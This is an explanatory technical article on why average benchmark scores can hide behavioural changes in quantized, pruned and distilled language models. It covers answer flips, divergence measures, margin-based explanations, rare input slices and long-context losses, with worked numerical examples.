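# Testing compressed and distilled AI models for failures that benchmark scores miss

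## How models are compressed and distilled, and which scores are reported

Model compression turns a trained neural network into one that needs less memory or computation and should do the same job. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, fitted OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, onto a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor by storing each weight in 3 bits. At the usual 16 bits, the model needs five such processors.

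Engineers reduce the cost of running a model in three main ways. They store each weight with fewer bits (quantization), remove parts of the network (pruning), or train a smaller network to imitate a larger one (distillation). People usually rely on a few average scores to judge whether the cheaper model can replace the original. An average can stay the same even when individual answers change or the model fails on rare inputs or long tasks, so researchers have looked for other tests.

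### Quantization

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It lays an evenly spaced grid between the smallest and largest weight in a group and moves every weight to the closest grid point. With b bits the grid has 2^b points, so 4 bits allow 16. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

code = round((x − min) / s), where s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

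Here x is a weight and s is the distance between grid points. The computer stores the short codes and one copy of min and s for the whole group. It recovers each weight as min + s × code. For five weights with a range of 0.75, s = 0.75 / 15 = 0.05.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
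| 0.11 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser. If 2.70 replaces 0.45, s grows to 0.20, and 0.02 and 0.11 both become 0.10. Practical schemes therefore divide the weights into small groups, often of 128, each with its own grid.

Two widely used refinements of rounding, GPTQ and AWQ, use calibration data, a small sample of text that engineers run through the model during compression to see which weights matter most to its outputs. For GPTQ, Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages from crawled web pages, each 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). GPTQ rounds a layer's weights column by column and after each step adjusts the weights not yet rounded, so that the layer's outputs on the calibration data stay close to the original ones. Before rounding, AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) enlarges the weights that multiply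 the largest inputs and shrinks those inputs to match, which reduces the rounding error where it would affect the outputs most.

Engineers can also quantize activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it runs. The label W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. W4A4 means 4 bits for both, which is harder to do well. Even the full label is a poor guide to quality. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 76 quantized configurations from five model families, and at the same bit-width, performance ranges from largely retained to severely degraded, depending on model size, method and task.

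### Pruning

The oldest form of pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. A small weight can still matter if its input is large, so Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) multiplied the size of each weight by the typical size of its input on calibration data and removed the weights with the lowest products (*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*). Removing half the weights this way lowered mean accuracy on seven question sets from 67.08% to 67.03% for LLaMA-2-70B and from 59.71% to 56.24% for LLaMA-2-7B.

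Unstructured pruning sets individual weights throughout a network to zero. According to *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), it brings no relevant gain in speed or memory, even with specialized software. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as layers or attention heads (the components that relate one token to others), and makes models faster. However, it tends to reduce accuracy more for the same share of weights removed, according to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026). *REAP the Experts* (2025) describes a variant for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. This variant removes the experts that contribute least to a layer's output.

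### Distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name. In the paper, a small "student" network learned from the full set of probabilities produced by a large "teacher" network, as well as from the correct answers. Those probabilities show which wrong answers are more plausible than others. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 when trained on its own and 74 when it also learned to match the large one.

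A second experiment in the same paper shows how an average can mislead. Hinton and colleagues left every 3 out of the student's training data. The student still misread only about 2% of the test images (206 of 10,000), but it misread 13% of the threes (133 of 1,010). Raising a single number, the student's built-in bias towards answering "3", corrected most of these errors, and the student then got 98.6% of the threes right.

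A student language model can learn to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, or it can train on text the teacher generated, which works even when those probabilities are hidden. Methods also differ in which model generates the text or actions used for training. In off-policy distillation, the student imitates the teacher's output. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own output and the teacher scores it, often token by token.

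*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain the difference. Off-policy training is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches, while on-policy training is like having a coach grade every move of the novice's own games. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give a mathematical example in which a student takes a wrong step in a solution and can no longer use the teacher's original solution to work out how to continue.

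Developers use both forms today. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models whose developers used on-policy distillation. In many of these cases, the teachers are specialists of the same size as the student, so the aim is to merge skills rather than save money. The Qwen3 developers used on-policy distillation in the older way, with a large teacher and small students.

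### Perplexity and average accuracy

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. At each position the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. 4-bit GPTQ raised the perplexity of OPT-175B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 8.34 to 8.37, while plain round-to-nearest raised it to 10.54. Newer models also show small increases at 4 bits, at least when they are large. In *AAAC* (2026), round-to-nearest with a separate grid for every 16 weights raises the perplexity of Qwen3.5-27B on web text from 10.47 to 10.64, and that of the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B from 13.79 to 15.60.

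Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that changes in token probabilities can cancel out in the average used to calculate perplexity. For example, if the original model gives two successive tokens a probability of 1/8 each and the compressed model gives them 1/4 and 1/16, both models have a perplexity of exactly 8, even though both probabilities changed.

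Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, quantized the activations of four models to 4 bits and asked them factual questions without any reference text. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings compared within the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more correct answers. But in the settings tuned for the best perplexity, perplexity rose 6–16% while accuracy fell 10–23%. So perplexity looks like a sound way to choose between two quantization methods, but a poor way to estimate how much accuracy either one loses.

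The other standard score is average accuracy on fixed question sets, many of them multiple-choice. Papers usually report both. *APEX4* (2026) reports WikiText-2 perplexity and accuracy on five question sets for its 4-bit method, and *MosaicQuant* (2026) reports WikiText-2 perplexity and average accuracy over six.

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. The table shows how much of their original average score the models kept on two collections of question sets when their weights were stored in 4 bits. The older collection covers school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and the newer one is harder.

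| Llama 3.1 model | Original average, older sets | 4-bit average, older sets | Share kept, older sets | Share kept, newer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 74.06 | 73.11 | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| 70 billion | 84.40 | 84.00 | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| 405 billion | 86.79 | 86.78 | 99.98% | 98.9% |

Figures like these are the basis for the common view that 4-bit weights are nearly lossless. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so even an uncompressed model's benchmark scores vary by about 1% from run to run. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) calls a compressed model "task-lossless" if its accuracy stays within that variation. The paper's own method met this standard with as little as 3.3 bits per weight.

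### From an unchanged score to a replacement

Developers rarely explain how they get from such a score to a decision. Dutta and colleagues describe the central assumption that a compressed model can serve as an equivalent replacement if it keeps its benchmark accuracy. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The average score is unchanged.
2. The test items represent the inputs that the model will meet in use.
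3. An unchanged score means unchanged behaviour.
4. So the compressed model can replace the original.

Premise 1 can be false without anyone noticing, because a score on a limited number of questions depends partly on luck. A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values for the true result; the method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. A *paired comparison*, in which both models answer the same questions, makes the interval narrower. Suppose that on 1,000 shared questions, the compressed model gets 30 wrong that the original got right, and 20 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 1 point, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −2.4 to +0.4 points, so this result is consistent with no change. If the models had each answered a different set of 1,000 questions with around 80% accuracy, the interval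 would extend about 3.5 points on either side of the measured change.

Detecting small score differences requires large tests. According to *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), a test needs roughly 4,000 to 16,000 paired items for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change, if the models differ in correctness on 5–20% of items. With enough data, even a half-point difference can be detected. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), two 4-bit formats differ by 0.59 points, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.81.

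Premise 2, that the test items represent use, fails under *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained, calibrated or tested on and those it is given later. One example is the student trained without any 3s. In another, Lin and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit model on medical abstracts and tested it on office emails, and vice versa. Perplexity was 2.3 to 4.9 points higher with GPTQ, and 0.5 to 0.6 higher with AWQ, than when the calibration text was the same kind as the test text.

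A change of task can have a similar effect. On the question sets that Kurtić and colleagues used to compare methods, AWQ cost the smallest Llama 3.1 model 0.8 points and GPTQ cost it 1.0. On open-ended chat and programming, AWQ cost 4.3 points and GPTQ 1.4. Anyone choosing by the question sets would have picked the method that did worse at the work. (For the 70-billion-weight model the gap on open-ended tasks was under a point.)

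Premise 2 has a deeper problem when a model's outputs affect what it sees next. An *open-loop test* uses fixed, recorded inputs. For example, researchers might show a driving model recorded video and compare its steering with the human driver's. In a *closed-loop test*, the model steers a simulated car, and its steering changes the next image. Software agents also work in a closed loop. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, describes this as a cycle in which an agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent chooses its next action based on what it then observes. Perplexity is an open-loop test, since the model always continues from the recorded text and never from its own mistakes. In a closed loop, small errors can compound, and no fixed list of test items can contain the situations that a particular model's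 own actions will create.

Premise 3, that an unchanged score means unchanged behaviour, is false when gains and losses cancel. This can happen with answer flips, where one model gets an item right and the other gets it wrong. Helcig and colleagues also defined a stricter standard, "distribution-lossless", which requires the original and compressed models to agree on at least 99% of tokens when their random choices are matched as closely as possible. Matching behaviour this closely took 5 to 6 bits per weight, whereas 3.3 could be enough to preserve accuracy.

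*Rare cases*, inputs that belong to the expected data but seldom occur, can undermine either of these premises. If the test set contains none of them, it does not represent actual use. If it contains them in their true proportion, they barely affect the average score. For example, when one question in 5,000 concerns a dangerous drug interaction, a compressed model that gets every such question wrong loses at most 0.02 percentage points.

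Dutta and colleagues grant that accuracy alone might be enough where the real task closely matches the benchmark. For example, a company that uses a model only to sort support requests, and tests it on a large sample of its own requests, may not care which requests changed category after compression as long as the share sorted correctly stays the same. They argue that free-form writing is different because an accuracy score based on the first token of an answer can be a poor guide to the text that follows.

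## Whether the compressed model gives the same answers

Accuracy and perplexity are measured by comparing each model's output with correct answers or an existing text. Dutta and colleagues call these capability metrics. They argue that distance metrics, which compare the two models' outputs directly, are the better test here because compression aims to produce a model that behaves like the original, not a more capable one.

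### Flips behind an unchanged score

Suppose that the original and the compressed model answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 700 right.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both models have an accuracy of 70%, yet 100 answers, or 10%, flipped. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models both have accuracy a, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and a. At 70% accuracy, this range is 40% to 70%, so up to 60% of the answers could flip without changing the score.

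Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. They applied up to six quantization schemes to each of five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, then compared the quantized models with the 16-bit originals on seven question sets. The table shows three of the schemes on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Each cell gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, then the share of answers that flipped. Bitsandbytes is a widely used quantization library.

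| Model | Original accuracy | 8-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit bitsandbytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.21% | +0.08 / 0.60% | −0.62 / 7.50% | −1.51 / 10.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.54% | +0.07 / 0.43% | −0.15 / 6.36% | −1.31 / 8.09% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.17% | −0.01 / 0.26% | −0.76 / 4.05% | −0.78 / 5.65% |
| Yi 6B | 62.95% | +0.15 / 1.40% | −1.00 / 7.66% | −2.07 / 10.90% |
| Yi 34B | 74.89% | +0.03 / 1.05% | −0.68 / 4.47% | −1.57 / 7.44% |

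Llama 2 13B is almost equally accurate when compressed with 8-bit GPTQ or 4-bit AWQ, but the number of flips (answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right) differs about fifteenfold. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the MMLU flips by a further 43%.

Pruning had a similar effect. As the researchers removed more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, flips rose almost linearly while accuracy hardly changed. Flips were also common when a model had to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 4-bit quantization raised the accuracy of the Llama 2 70B chat model from 43.3% to 44.2%, but 18.3% of its answers flipped. On trivia questions, which were easier for the model, 4.7% flipped.

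Some decisions flip for reasons other than compression. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, restarting the software that serves a 4-bit model flips up to 22 decisions, compared with nearly 140 from quantization.

Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, to test whether flips matter to someone using the model. GPT-4 graded the replies out of ten. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more points on MT-Bench. The pattern was less clear among the smaller models, where two quantized versions of Llama 2 13B beat the original by about 0.3 points. The researchers attributed this to noise in GPT-4's grading. They also read the 70B model's replies and found about 30 questions on which the quantized versions did worse. For example,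 when a user asked for only the books published after 1980, the 4-bit model included books from 1954. The researchers acknowledge that this reading was subjective, and they describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed in ways that may or may not worsen performance on a particular task.

### Measuring distance without an answer key

Answer flips need questions with right answers. Ordinary text has none, but researchers can still compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token. Let p(v) be the original's probability for token v at some position, and q(v) the compressed model's probability after reading exactly the same preceding text. Three measures are common, each averaged over all positions in the text:

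- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))
- Total variation = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|
- Token flip rate = the share of positions at which the two models have different most probable tokens

The sums run over every token in the vocabulary. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move between tokens to turn one model's prediction into the other's, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence is also 0 when the predictions match, but it has no upper limit. It becomes very large when the compressed model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the original.

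A vocabulary of three tokens shows how the measures behave (KL uses natural logarithms).

| Prediction | Token A | Token B | Token C | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | – | A |
| Mild compression | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.023 | A |
| Stronger compression | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.090 | B |

The stronger compression moves twice as much probability as the mild one, so total variation doubles. KL divergence almost quadruples because, for small changes, it grows with the square of their size.

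*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) shows that that square makes KL figures hard to interpret. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, using nine methods that included several kinds of quantization and pruning, removing layers, and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio then measured all three distances on five collections of text. The token flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. So if the total variation is 0.04, we can expect about 4% of the model's top tokens to have changed.

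KL is harder to interpret directly. The token flip rate grows roughly in proportion to the disturbance, and KL to its square, so the flip rate is roughly proportional to the square root of KL. But reports average KL over all tokens first, and the same average can correspond to different flip rates, depending on how evenly the differences are spread across tokens. For example, if every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another a quarter of the tokens have a KL of 0.04 and the rest have zero, both texts average 0.01. The average of the square roots is 0.10 in the first text and 0.05 in the second, so the second should have about half the flip rate.

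Mathematical solutions resemble the second text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the difference. Across models and texts, the number of flips for a given square root of KL varied fourfold. Felicio then compared pairs of compressed copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were measured on the same text, ranking by KL got their order wrong in 0.2% of pairs. When the models and texts differed, KL gave the wrong order in 10.8% of pairs and total variation in 1.3%. KL is therefore sound for ranking methods within one experiment but riskier for comparing figures from two papers.

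The ratio near one is an empirical pattern with exceptions. Felicio registered predictions for Python code in advance, and the ratio stayed near one for all eight models tested, at 0.98 to 1.05. In a second registered test, on three models outside the original study, it fell to 0.91 on code for one of them. Its meaning also depends on where the probabilities come from. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a 4-bit model whose accuracy on everyday physics questions slipped from 68.9% to 68.7%, with 4.84% of answers flipped and a total variation of 0.56. These figures are consistent with Felicio's ratio because Qamar and colleagues measured total variation on the single token after the question, but chose each answer by scoring the full text of the options. Much of the probability could therefore move without changing which option won.

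KL can also be miscalculated. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that, with low-precision arithmetic, the standard routine is least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original. Engineers most often have to choose among these models.

### Why nearly tied answers change

Although compression only adds error, it turns wrong answers into right ones almost as often as it turns right answers into wrong ones. The explanation is the margin, which is the lead of a model's first choice over its second.

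Let g be this lead at some position, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Compression changes the lead by some amount Δ. The second choice overtakes the first only if Δ is negative and larger in size than g, so a small disturbance can change only the decisions that were nearly tied. To estimate how many, assume that:

- leads close to zero are evenly spread, with a share ρ of all positions per unit of g
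- compression widens leads as often as it narrows them
- no third token overtakes both

A shift that narrows the lead by |Δ| then flips the positions whose lead was below |Δ|, a share of ρ × |Δ|. Only half of the shifts narrow the lead, so

token flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ × average |Δ|

For example, if 10% of positions have a lead below 1, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average shift is 0.2, about 1% of the top tokens change. Felicio tested this formula on real models. Where the lead was small, compression narrowed it 50.4% of the time, and the top token changed 0.93 to 1.09 times as often as predicted, depending on the text.

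The same reasoning explains why total variation is so close to the flip rate. If only two tokens have any real probability, the first has probability σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), and a small shift Δ in the lead g moves σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)) × |Δ| of probability. The factor σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)) is the slope of σ, and σ rises from ½ to 1 as g goes from zero to infinity, so summing over evenly spread leads again gives ½ × ρ × average |Δ|. In real text, two effects change the ratio of flips to total variation, but they largely cancel. Large leads are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and other tokens also gain and lose probability, which lowers it.

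A token can flip only if the total variation at its position is at least half of the first choice's lead in probability. In the three-token example, A leads B by 0.3. A's loss and B's gain must together cover that lead, and neither can exceed the total probability moved, so at least 0.15 must move. This condition also limits the number of flips in a whole text, but that limit is loose. The typical compressed copy had only 16% of the flips it allows.

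Margins also explain why gains and losses nearly balance. Dutta and colleagues found that the Llama 2 70B chat model's average lead in probability on MMLU was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Its wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones. The model had more right answers to begin with, so that smaller share still lowered accuracy by about 3.2 points. The wrong answers that changed made up about 4.9% of all questions. Roughly half of them became right, more than the one in three expected by chance, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points and left a net loss of 0.8 points.

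The margin account works best for small errors spread throughout the network. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested it on Laya, a 421-million-weight model that reads a text and picks one of several named options. They paired items that flipped under 4-bit rounding with items that did not, and in 91% of pairs the flipped item had the smaller margin in the original model. A margin-based forecast predicted the flip rate under rounding to within 1.1 points, but missed by up to 9.0 points when they deleted layers or parts of layers. Total variation also failed to track flips when they deleted layers. In Felicio's larger language models, removing layers caused only about 6% fewer flips than other methods at the same KL, so how widely the account applies seems to depend on the model.

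### How closely students match their teachers

Unlike a quantized model, which starts from the original's weights, a distilled student usually has its own weights and might match its teacher's accuracy by getting different questions right. To check, researchers measure agreement, the share of inputs on which the student and the teacher give the same answer, right or wrong.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often student image classifiers give the same answers as their teachers. On handwritten digits, a student with the same architecture as its teacher reached over 99% agreement once it had enough training images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the best agreement was about 86%, for a student trained to imitate the combined predictions of five networks.

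Agreement figures need a baseline, because two accurate models agree often even if neither has learned from the other. A model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of items. To provide a baseline, Stanton and colleagues trained more students to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did, so much of the apparent imitation came from both models classifying the same images correctly.

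Agreement was low even when the student and teacher had the same design, so the student's size was not the main obstacle. In one such case, the student matched the teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. When the student's weights started 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement on the training images rose to nearly 100%, so there were weights that closely matched the teacher's answers, but ordinary training had not found them.

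Closer imitation did not always improve accuracy either. When one network taught an identical one, more training images brought the student closer to the teacher but lowered the student's accuracy. With a stronger teacher made of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also examines networks that learn from identical ones, but it reports that students that agreed more with the teacher gained more from distillation, although none agreed perfectly.

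For language models, the link between agreeing with the teacher and performing well looks weak. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smallest students' average scores by around 10%. On 12 of the 14 tasks where the researchers could compare final answers, agreement with the teacher did not correlate statistically significantly with the student's performance. On the other two, both sets of arithmetic word problems, the correlation was negative (−0.63 and −0.37), so students that did better tended to agree with the teacher less. The wording of the students' reasoning also had little connection with their success. These correlations appear to pool students of different sizes, so they do not show what would happen if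 one student imitated its teacher more closely.

Distillation can still bring a damaged model much closer to the original. After Khan and Tiwari deleted 12 of Laya's layers, 44% of its decisions differed from the original's on items like its training data. A short round of distillation cut this to 9%, but 45% still differed on public exam questions unlike the training data.

### When a changed answer is a better one

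The obvious objection to distance measures is that a flip may be an improvement. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, make it precise by splitting the number of flips from their direction. If V of N answers flip, and a fraction f of those flips are improvements, then

compressed score = original score + V × (2f − 1) / N

In the example of 1,000 questions, there are 100 flips (V = 100) and half are improvements (f = 0.5), so the score does not change. If only 40 of the flips were improvements, the score would fall by 2 points. A distance measure can estimate V, but the change in score also depends on f.

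Across 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a higher KL went with a lower average score on tasks such as programming, mathematics and using software tools. The rank correlations were −0.72 and −0.86, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. In this group, KL still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55) but had little relation to their direction.

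The researchers had set the group's boundary at the point where the correlation stopped being significant, so the result was partly built in. They therefore repeated the test on all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. With only 18 and 22 versions in these groups, they could have missed a modest correlation. Even so, KL did not help predict which model would solve an individual problem. When exactly one of two quantized models solved a programming task, it was the one with the lower KL 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

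In a starker case from Felicio, two pruning methods applied to the same small model, Gemma-3-4B, produced the same KL divergence from the original on mathematics problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One method lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

These results limit what distance can be used for, but models with equal accuracy can still behave differently. For someone who wants the best score on a task, KL is useful for ruling out badly damaged versions, but the rest still need to be tested on the task itself. Other users need the compressed model to give the same answers as the original, right or wrong. For example, a company may have reviewed the original's answers to its customers' most common questions one by one. After compression, it has to review every answer that changed, including the improved ones. Exact agreement also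 matters in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a large one keeps those that match its own choice. In Felicio's tests of this method with real serving software, total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens to within 1.1–2.4% on average.

KL, total variation and the token flip rate are open-loop measures, like perplexity, so they miss what happens when the compressed model continues from its own output. If 1% of tokens flipped independently, 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one flip. Real flips cluster, so the actual share would be lower. After the first flip, the two models are no longer continuing the same text. They may reach the same conclusion in different words, or the compressed model may build on an error. Answer flips on written solutions, such as the 18.3% on GSM8K, measure only the final outcome of this process. An agent's success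 or failure on a task can also flip.

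## Rare cases, under-represented groups and long inputs

An average can hide serious damage to a small share of the inputs. To see how, divide a test set into slices, which are groups of items with something in common, such as a language, a topic or a length. If slice k makes up a share wₖ of the items, and accuracy on it changes by Δₖ, then

change in average accuracy = Σ wₖ × Δₖ

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 40% on 5% of the items and stays the same on the rest. The average falls by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. If accuracy on the other 95% instead rises by 2.1 points, the average stays about the same. When the drop affects a smaller share of the items, its effect on the average soon becomes too small to notice.

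| Share of items in the slice | Items in a 1,000-question test | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2 points |
| 1% | 10 | 0.4 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.04 points |

Testers need to know which answers flipped as well as how many. The collapse in the first row flips about 2% of all answers, which would be easy to miss among the 4–8% that 4-bit AWQ flipped on MMLU in tests by Dutta and colleagues.

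### Rare cases and unfamiliar inputs

The same input can be both a rare case and an example of distribution shift, depending on which data it is compared with. For a model trained mostly on English with some Swahili, a question in Swahili is a rare case. If engineers then calibrated the compressed model only on English web pages, the question is also an example of distribution shift relative to the calibration data.

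Whether examples already exist matters more for testing. If users have been sending Swahili questions, testers can collect more of them from the logs; otherwise they have to find or write new ones.

### What pruned networks get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of uneven damage in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs. For each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average.

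Without needing correct labels, they also looked for individual images on which the original and compressed networks disagreed. They flagged an image if the most common answer among the 30 original networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 compressed ones.

| Version | Average accuracy | Categories flagged | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
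| 8-bit numbers (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Pruning half the weights lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it changed the relative accuracy of 170 categories. Relative accuracy rose in some of them, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

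The original networks classified only about 40% of the flagged images correctly, compared with 77% of all images. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 flagged and unflagged images. The participants judged the official label wrong or impossible to confirm for 20% of the flagged images and 9% of the others. About 59% of the flagged images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of crab, were needed for 44% of the flagged images and 9% of the others. Blurred and otherwise corrupted images were about equally common in both groups.

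Many of these images had no clear right answer, which fits the finding that compression mostly changes nearly tied decisions. The method also flagged about 2,000 images after a switch to 16-bit numbers, which barely affects a network, so some of the disagreement may not reflect damage.

Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, tested rarity more directly. They trained models on religious magazines to translate from English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. They then compared the models' scores on two test sets from the same source, one made up of especially frequent sentences and the other a random sample that included more unusual ones. With up to 80% of the weights removed, the models kept at least 95% of their original BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. With 90% or more removed, scores fell more sharply on the random sample.

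The German results make the pattern less clear. The 90%-pruned model scored slightly higher than the original on the least typical sentences in the random sample (23.1 against 22.4), but lower on those in the frequent set (29.5 against 31.4). When people rated 500 translations on a six-point scale, the average difference between the original and pruned models was at most 0.14 points in any language.

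Pruning even helped on some unfamiliar text. When Ahia and colleagues limited training to 200,000 sentences per language, the 90%-pruned models beat the unpruned ones on text from other sources, including software documentation. The researchers suggest that the pruned models had memorized fewer peculiarities of the magazines used for training. The advantage disappeared when they trained on all 1.9 million German sentences.

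In later work on language models, the rarest inputs do not always suffer most. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, had quantized models write biographies of well-known and obscure subjects. Factual accuracy fell most for the best-known subjects, by up to 3.7 points. The original models already did badly on the obscure ones, so there was less accuracy to lose. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of pruning, quantization and distillation, finds that factual recall survives compression best, while multi-step reasoning, instruction-following and performance in languages other than English suffer more.

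### Long inputs

Most earlier tests of quantized models used inputs of under 2,000 tokens. Mekala and colleagues used 9,700 test examples, many with inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. They applied five quantization methods to five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Three tasks had long inputs: finding facts hidden in English text, doing the same in 26 languages, and judging claims about whole books. In the other two, the models wrote biographies and short stories.

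Averaged over all tasks and models, the two 8-bit methods lost 0.2 and 0.8 points. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and bitsandbytes 6.9. Losses at 4 bits tended to grow with input length, and the worst method lost an average of 23 points at 128,000 tokens.

The largest loss was on the multilingual search task, where 4-bit bitsandbytes lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. A 59-point fall in one of five models lowers their average by almost 12 points, so this one model probably accounts for much of the average loss on that task. Even at 8 bits, GPTQ lowered the same Llama model's score by 11.1 points on the questions about books, though not by a similar amount on the search tasks.

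Engineers can also quantize the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores for every token it has read. The cache grows with the input, so compressing it saves the most memory on long texts. *D-Quant* (2026) reports how Qwen3-8B performed on a set of search tasks when an existing method called KIVI compressed its cache to 2.25 bits.

| Input length (tokens) | Original | With KIVI | Loss in points |
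|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.66% | 84.22% | 10.4 |
| 16,000 | 93.29% | 78.36% | 14.9 |
| 64,000 | 78.78% | 48.33% | 30.5 |
| 128,000 | 72.13% | 33.83% | 38.3 |

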